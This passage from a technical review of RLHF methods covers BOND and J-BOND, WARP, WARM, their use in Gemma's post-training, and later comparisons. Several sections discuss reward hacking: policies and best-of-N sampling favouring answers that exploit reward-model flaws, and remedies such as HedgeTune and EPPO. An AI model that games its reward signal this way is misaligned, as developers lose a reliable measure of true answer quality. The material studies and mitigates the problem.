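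The match is exact at the median and close nearby. At the 10th percentile the expected reward is −2.25 and the true log quantile is −2.30. At the 1st percentile they are −2.72 and −4.61, so J-BOND penalizes the worst answers much less than the log quantile would. At the 90th percentile they are −0.03 and −0.11, and the reward barely distinguishes good answers from excellent ones. These gaps may matter little in practice, because the anchor follows the policy and most of the policy's answers should stay near the middle of the anchor's range. Sessa and colleagues also tried rewarding answers that fall between the two anchor answers, but saw no gain.

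The extra KL term limits the size of each update, but it pulls towards the moving anchor and not towards the SFT model. (The pseudocode in both published versions gives this term the wrong sign, which would push the policy away from the anchor. The measured effect of γ agrees with the intended sign.)

### Experiments on Gemma

Sessa and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2B and 7B on conversation prompts, with 128 prompts per batch, a large existing reward model and equal weight on the two divergences. On the 7B model, they compared an EMA anchor (η = 0.02) with an anchor reset to the current policy every 50 steps. The reward rose equally fast in both runs, but the EMA run had clearly lower KL. On the 2B model, updating the anchor faster made the reward rise faster. With η fixed at 0.05, increasing γ from 0 to 2 slowed the drift from the SFT model and improved the trade-off between reward and KL.

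The main comparison was between J-BOND and REINFORCE on Gemma 7B, with REINFORCE run at β = 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. A larger β gave REINFORCE a lower reward and a lower KL. J-BOND kept gaining reward without requiring a choice of β, and its reward-KL front was better than those of all four REINFORCE runs. However, REINFORCE was anchored to the fixed SFT model, while J-BOND's anchor moved, and the WARP experiments had shown that a moving anchor alone gets REINFORCE past its plateaus. The comparison therefore does not show how much of J-BOND's lead comes from imitating best-of-N and how much from the anchor. The reward in these plots is again the reward model's score.

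For the 2025 conference version, Sessa and colleagues tested the even mixture on Gemma 7B, where it again beat either divergence alone. They also added evaluations that do not use the training reward. J-BOND beat REINFORCE by 54.2 to 45.4 on GSM8K and by 31.2 to 26.6 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its gains were small on MATH (28.0 against 26.8) and on the reasoning collection BIG-Bench Hard (54.1 against 53.3). The researchers picked the best of several checkpoints for each method and gave no error margins.

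Sessa and colleagues also had Gemini compare the policies' answers with those of Mistral's models, using the same scale as WARP. J-BOND scored 0.01 to 0.03 higher than REINFORCE. They call this advantage consistent and significant, but differences this small are weak evidence of better answers.

### Released models and an indirect comparison with WARP

J-BOND was in use before its publication. According to the July 2024 version of the paper, it was used to fine-tune Gemma 1.1 (2B and 7B), the programming model CodeGemma 1.1, and RecurrentGemma (2B and 9B), which replaces most of the usual attention mechanism with a recurrent one. Gemma 1.1 was already available in June, when Ramé and colleagues included it in their evaluation of WARP.

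That evaluation offers an indirect comparison of the two methods, since neither paper tests one directly against the other. The J-BOND run from the conference version faced the same three opponents:

| Policy, all Gemma 7B | vs Mistral 7B v1 | vs Mistral 7B v2 | vs Mixtral 8x7B | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, fixed anchor | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.04 | Sessa and colleagues |
| J-BOND | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.07 | Sessa and colleagues |
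| Gemma 1.1 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.08 | Ramé and colleagues |
| One REINFORCE run, EMA anchor | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.07 | Ramé and colleagues |
| WARP, iteration 3 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.18 | Ramé and colleagues |

Both J-BOND models perform about as well as a single REINFORCE run with an EMA anchor, and all three perform worse than WARP. On GSM8K, too, the J-BOND run scores close to Gemma 1.1 and well below WARP.

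This settles little about the algorithms, because Gemma 1.1 is a finished product and neither paper establishes that it shared WARP's SFT model, reward model, prompts or length of training. WARP also trained for longer and gave longer answers, both of which worked in its favour. The two papers may have used different prompts and judges, so their scores are not exactly comparable. The table does support the suspicion that a moving anchor accounts for much of J-BOND's advantage over ordinary REINFORCE. A direct test would train J-BOND and EMA-anchored REINFORCE from the same starting model, with the same reward model and computing budget.

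### Other ways to distil best-of-N

Several groups had the idea at about the same time. The method most similar to BOND is variational best-of-N, or vBoN, by Amini and colleagues at ETH Zürich. It has the same target distribution but uses only the backward KL and a fixed N. Raising N adds no computation to training, because N is only a number in the objective. The heavy computation is in estimating the quantiles beforehand, for which they drew 200 answers per prompt in their summarization experiment.

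The vBoN paper, unlike BOND, evaluated its method with a separate, larger reward model that took no part in training. It used vBoN with N = 100 to train a 2.8-billion-parameter policy to summarize Reddit posts, and compared this policy with one trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on the ordinary RLHF objective. By the separate model's scores, vBoN was clearly better at low sampling temperatures, where outputs are less random, and about equal at higher ones. Actual best-of-100 sampling scored higher than both, so distillation recovered only part of the gain.

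Sessa and colleagues object that estimating quantiles beforehand, as vBoN does, is impractical with millions of prompts. They compared J-BOND with a version of vBoN that uses J-BOND's two-sample reward, for five values of N from 4 to 512, and J-BOND had the better Pareto front. This version lacks the careful quantile estimate that vBoN depends on, so the result is stronger evidence about the value of iteration and the forward KL than about vBoN as originally designed.

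BoNBoN, a training method from Gui and colleagues, learns from the best and worst of N answers. It imitates the best and adds a contrastive loss that sets how much more likely the best should become relative to the worst. Gui and colleagues report high win rates with little change to other aspects of the text. However, Amini and colleagues, who developed the rival method vBoN, found that BoNBoN accounted for only 4% of the points on the Pareto front of win rate against KL in a film-review test, while vBoN accounted for 50%.

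In WIND, released three months after BOND, Yang and colleagues consider that iterative BOND needs too many samples per round, although J-BOND had already cut the number to three per prompt. They replace the game behind iterated best-of-N with a simpler one that has nearly the same solution when the KL penalty is small, and they need only two answers per prompt. Over three rounds on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, WIND rose from 7.99 to 8.20 on MT-Bench, a conversation test that GPT-4 grades out of 10, while their variant of J-BOND fell from 7.86 to 7.78. The drop is consistent with overoptimization, but it is small enough to be noise, and the variant ran in another method's code with a model that compares pairs of answers instead of BOND's reward model.

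## Use in Gemma and later tests, 2024 to 2026

Developers can use WARM, BOND and WARP together because they change different parts of RLHF. WARM provides the reward model, BOND provides the training objective, and WARP merges the finished runs. In a combined procedure, several J-BOND runs would use the same averaged reward model to rank their answers against the anchor's. WARP would then merge the runs and start the next cycle.

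Moving the weights back towards their starting point, as WARP does, would also limit the drift of iterative BOND. WARM would contribute less when combined with BOND, because J-BOND uses only the reward model's ranking of three answers. WARM's more reliable scores would help only when they change that ranking.

### What Google discloses about Gemma

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 2* (2024) covers models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The developers ran the post-training pipeline several times with different hyperparameters and averaged the resulting models, citing WARP. In the WARP experiments, the runs differed only in prompt order. The paper omits the number of runs, the merging formula, and whether the developers repeated the training and merging or moved the merged weights back towards the initial weights.

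Google DeepMind trained Gemma 2 using a reinforcement learning algorithm similar to Gemma 1.1's and a reward model about ten times the size of the policy. Sessa and colleagues identify the Gemma 1.1 algorithm as J-BOND, so Gemma 2 probably used something close to BOND, although its developers cite neither BOND nor WARM.

All three names appear together in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). Post-training combined distillation from a large instruction-tuned teacher model with a reinforcement learning phase "based on improved versions of BOND", WARM and WARP. The section on post-training does not explain what the developers improved. The rewards included:

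- scores from weight-averaged reward models trained on human feedback;
- feedback from running the code that the policy wrote;
- checks of mathematical answers against known solutions.

WARM applies only to the first of these. The other two don't depend on a learned model of human preferences, though a policy can still exploit weak tests of its code.

Gemma 3 27B scored far higher than Gemma 2 27B, with 89.0 against 55.6 on MATH and 29.7 against 20.4 on LiveCodeBench, a coding test. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, its preliminary rating was 1338 against 1220. But Google DeepMind had also changed the architecture, pre-trained the 27B model by distillation instead of from scratch, and used rewards for mathematics and code that its account of Gemma 2 does not mention. The Gemma 3 report's tests of individual changes concentrate on architecture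 and vision, so readers cannot tell how much BOND, WARM or WARP contributed to the higher scores.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (July 2026) names none of the three methods in its text or references. It describes a "similar post-training approach" to Gemma 3's, with an added thinking mode in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Alexandre Ramé, first author of the WARP paper, and Pier Giuseppe Sessa, first author of the BOND paper, are both core contributors. Google DeepMind may well still use the methods, but the report does not confirm this. Gemma 4 31B scored 89.2 on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition, against 20.8 for Gemma 3 27B, and the thinking mode could account for much of that gap.

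### When best-of-N starts to pick worse answers

A policy that copies best-of-N also copies its mistakes, so BOND's users need to know how true quality changes as N grows. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, analyse this using the same reward quantiles as BOND. Let t(q) be the true quality of an answer at quantile q. The expected true quality under best-of-N is then

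f(N) = ∫₀¹ t(q) · N·q^(N−1) dq,

and if it has a peak, the peak lies where

∫₀¹ t(q) · (1 + N·log q) · q^(N−1) dq = 0.

The factor 1 + N·log q changes sign at q = e^(−1/N), which is the 88th percentile of the reward model's ranking for N = 8 and the 99th for N = 100. Raising N slightly shifts probability from answers below that point to answers above it. More sampling therefore stops helping once the answers above that point are no better, on balance, than those below it.

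Even if a reward model misjudges only a few of the highest-scoring answers, optimizing against it can start to lower quality within a few rounds. Suppose that an answer's true quality equals its reward quantile up to the 95th percentile, and that every answer above that is worthless because it exploits a flaw in the reward model. Expected quality is 0.45 for a single draw, peaks at 0.62 when N = 4, and falls to 0.39 when N = 16. Iterative BOND doubles N in each round, so it would reach the peak after two rounds, and after four the policy would be worse than the SFT model. If only the top 1% were worthless, the peak would move to N = 9 or 10.

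Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that f(N) either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once, so it can rise steadily, rise then fall, fall then rise, or fall steadily. They state this for any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too broad. Suppose that answers are good only if the reward model's score places them between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%. The share of good answers that best-of-N returns then rises from 40% at N = 1 to 61% at N = 3, drops to about 5% near N = 45, and climbs back to 63% by N = 1,000. The theorem holds if true quality changes direction at most once as the reward model's score rises.

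Their remedy, HedgeTune, is a method for finding the peak in advance. The developer scores a sample of answers with both the reward model and a trusted measure, such as a stronger model that is too expensive for routine use. HedgeTune converts the reward model's scores to quantiles and solves the equation above for N. It can also tune soft best-of-N, which picks one of the N answers at random with probability proportional to exp(λr). A small λ makes the choice depend less on the reward model, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-N.

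Khalaf and colleagues tested this in two settings. In the synthetic one, they had a 1.4-billion-parameter model generate 60,000 answers to a single prompt, then reversed the relation between score and true quality for the top-ranked answers. When they reversed it for only the top 5%, soft best-of-N with a tuned λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N once N reached about 50.

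The other setting followed Gao and colleagues' design. A gold reward model labelled between 10,000 and 80,000 pairs, with 25% label noise in some runs, and proxy reward models with 44 million parameters were trained on those pairs. Each proxy then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In the runs where true reward rose and then fell, tuning N or λ found the peak. When a proxy's scores conflict with the gold model's throughout, the best setting is λ = 0, which leaves the original model unchanged.

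These experiments tested sampling, not trained policies. The formula for f(N) also holds for any policy that matches best-of-N exactly, because it depends only on the distribution of answers. A developer with trusted scores for a sample of SFT answers could therefore estimate a good N for BOND, or a good number of rounds, before any training.

In practice, a distilled policy matches its target only approximately, and J-BOND replaces the log quantile with a coarser reward. Long training can also produce answers that the SFT model would almost never have written, and the calibration sample provides little information about them. The estimate is therefore a starting point, and the developer would still need to check trusted scores during training.

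Khalaf and colleagues propose best-of-Poisson, a sampling method that approximates the results of ordinary RLHF. It sets the number of samples to one plus a random Poisson variable and keeps the highest-scoring answer. If rewards are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence exceeds that of the optimal KL-penalized policy with the same expected reward by at most 0.007. Developers can use it to compare different strengths of the KL penalty without training a policy for each.

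### Pooling several models

HedgeTune adjusts how strongly sampling follows one reward model. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, extend the idea to a pool of models. They sample among N answers using a weighted sum of the models' scores. The sum can include reward model scores and language models' log-probabilities, and a weight can be negative if a model tends to be wrong. They set the weights by gradient ascent on a small set of prompts with trusted scores, to raise the average trusted score of the chosen answers.

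They also work out how much a pool can gain when its members make similar mistakes. In a simplified model with two possible answers, m equally good models and a correlation η between their errors, the pool is worth

m / (1 + η(m − 1))

independent models. At η = 0.5, ten models are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of models is worth more than two. The result assumes normally distributed scores and concerns adding scores, so it does not apply exactly to WARM, which averages weights. It still gives a reason to expect diminishing returns from WARM, whose members share their pre-training and their comparisons.

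Wang and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice science questions, using a vision-language model and an artificial reward model whose error rate they controlled, and on GSM8K, using a pool of four language models. They report that calibration made the results more robust to reward hacking without lowering performance. A developer could use the pooled score as the reward for BOND, but its weights would come from the original model's answers and might not suit a policy that had moved far from that model. Both tasks have known correct answers, which makes trusted scores much easier to obtain than in open conversation.

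### WARM as a baseline

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, compared their method, EPPO, with WARM and other methods. EPPO works on the policy instead of the reward model. For each token, it measures the difference in size between the signal entering the network's last layer and the signal leaving it. The researchers found that this difference grows during reinforcement learning, especially in answers that exploit the reward model. EPPO therefore subtracts a penalty from the reward when the difference departs from the SFT model's.

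They trained Llama3-8B on conversation and summarization and had GPT-4 compare EPPO's answers with each rival's, judging every pair in both orders. The table gives EPPO's win rate minus its loss rate in percentage points, so a smaller number means a stronger rival.

| Rival | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | AlpacaFarm | TL;DR summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 69 | 68 | 56 | 53 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 48 | 25 | 31 | 39 |
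| Ensemble, mean score | 55 | 55 | 41 | 32 |
| Ensemble, lowest score | 33 | 50 | 22 | 38 |
| Ensemble, mean with penalty for disagreement | 49 | 52 | 28 | 16 |
| WARM | 45 | 42 | 34 | 20 |

WARM came closer to EPPO than plain PPO did on all four test sets, and closer than the ensemble that averages scores. This is useful outside support for WARM, because its original experiments covered only summarization. WARM's results against the more cautious ensembles were mixed. The KL penalty did better than WARM on harmlessness and AlpacaFarm and worse on the other two sets.

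The evidence is indirect because each margin is between one method and EPPO. A method that loses to EPPO by less than PPO does could still lose to PPO in a direct comparison. Miao and colleagues also had more reason to tune their own method than the others.

Weight averaging is harder to test successfully when all the reward models share the same bias. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) reports that existing remedies, including averaged reward models, could not stop reinforcement learning from amplifying such a bias without making answers worse.

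### Moving anchors and merging in later reinforcement learning

Much recent reinforcement learning uses rewards that a program can check, such as whether a final answer is correct. Zhang and Ba tested the moving anchor with such rewards on mathematics, as well as on the search tasks where their WARP baseline did badly. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 40,000 problems. Across six test sets, GRPO averaged 50.3% alone and 52.8% with an EMA anchor. On AIME 2024, the score rose from 40.0% to 44.6%. The share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts also rose, so the gain on first attempts did not reduce variety.

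On the search tasks, the WARP baseline scored 10.6%, compared with 5.9% for the untrained model, so it had learned little. The description of the baseline covers only WARP's first stage, so the result provides little evidence about merging.

The way Zhang and Ba measured KL mattered more than the anchor. GRPO normally estimates KL from the single token the policy sampled. They instead computed it exactly for the most likely tokens and estimated only the remainder. With the EMA anchor, this raised the search average from 34.8% to 42.3% with forward KL, but only to 36.4% with backward KL. Forward KL also kept the policy's outputs more varied for most of training. BOND had included a forward term for a similar reason, although its target was the best-of-N distribution, not the anchor. Adding a term that discourages the policy from concentrating on its most likely tokens raised the backward KL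 result to 42.5%, so the advantage of forward KL is not fundamental.

Zhang and Ba got their best results when they moved the anchor 1% of the way towards the policy every ten steps. WARP moved it by the same fraction after every step, so its anchor followed about ten times as closely.

A moving reference has also helped with a learned reward model. In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, the reference is a mixture proportional to π_SFT^α · π_t^(1−α), where π_t is the current policy. Unlike an EMA anchor, this mixture keeps the SFT model's weight from fading during training. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model judged answers to 1,000 helpfulness prompts. Ordinary PPO beat the initial model 80.9% of the time, while two versions of PPO with the mixed reference beat it 88.4% and 90.4% of the time. The judge was not the reward model used in training, so these win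 rates are better evidence of improved answers than the higher reward-KL front.

Developers have also used merging for a different purpose than WARP's. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* describes a language model that had to follow precise instructions, call software functions and handle general requests. When its developers trained one policy on several of these rewards together, it became worse at following instructions because it gained more from the other rewards. They therefore trained three experts separately from the same SFT model and merged them with SLERP. They describe merging the models' full weights rather than their task vectors, so the result should be close to plain averaging.
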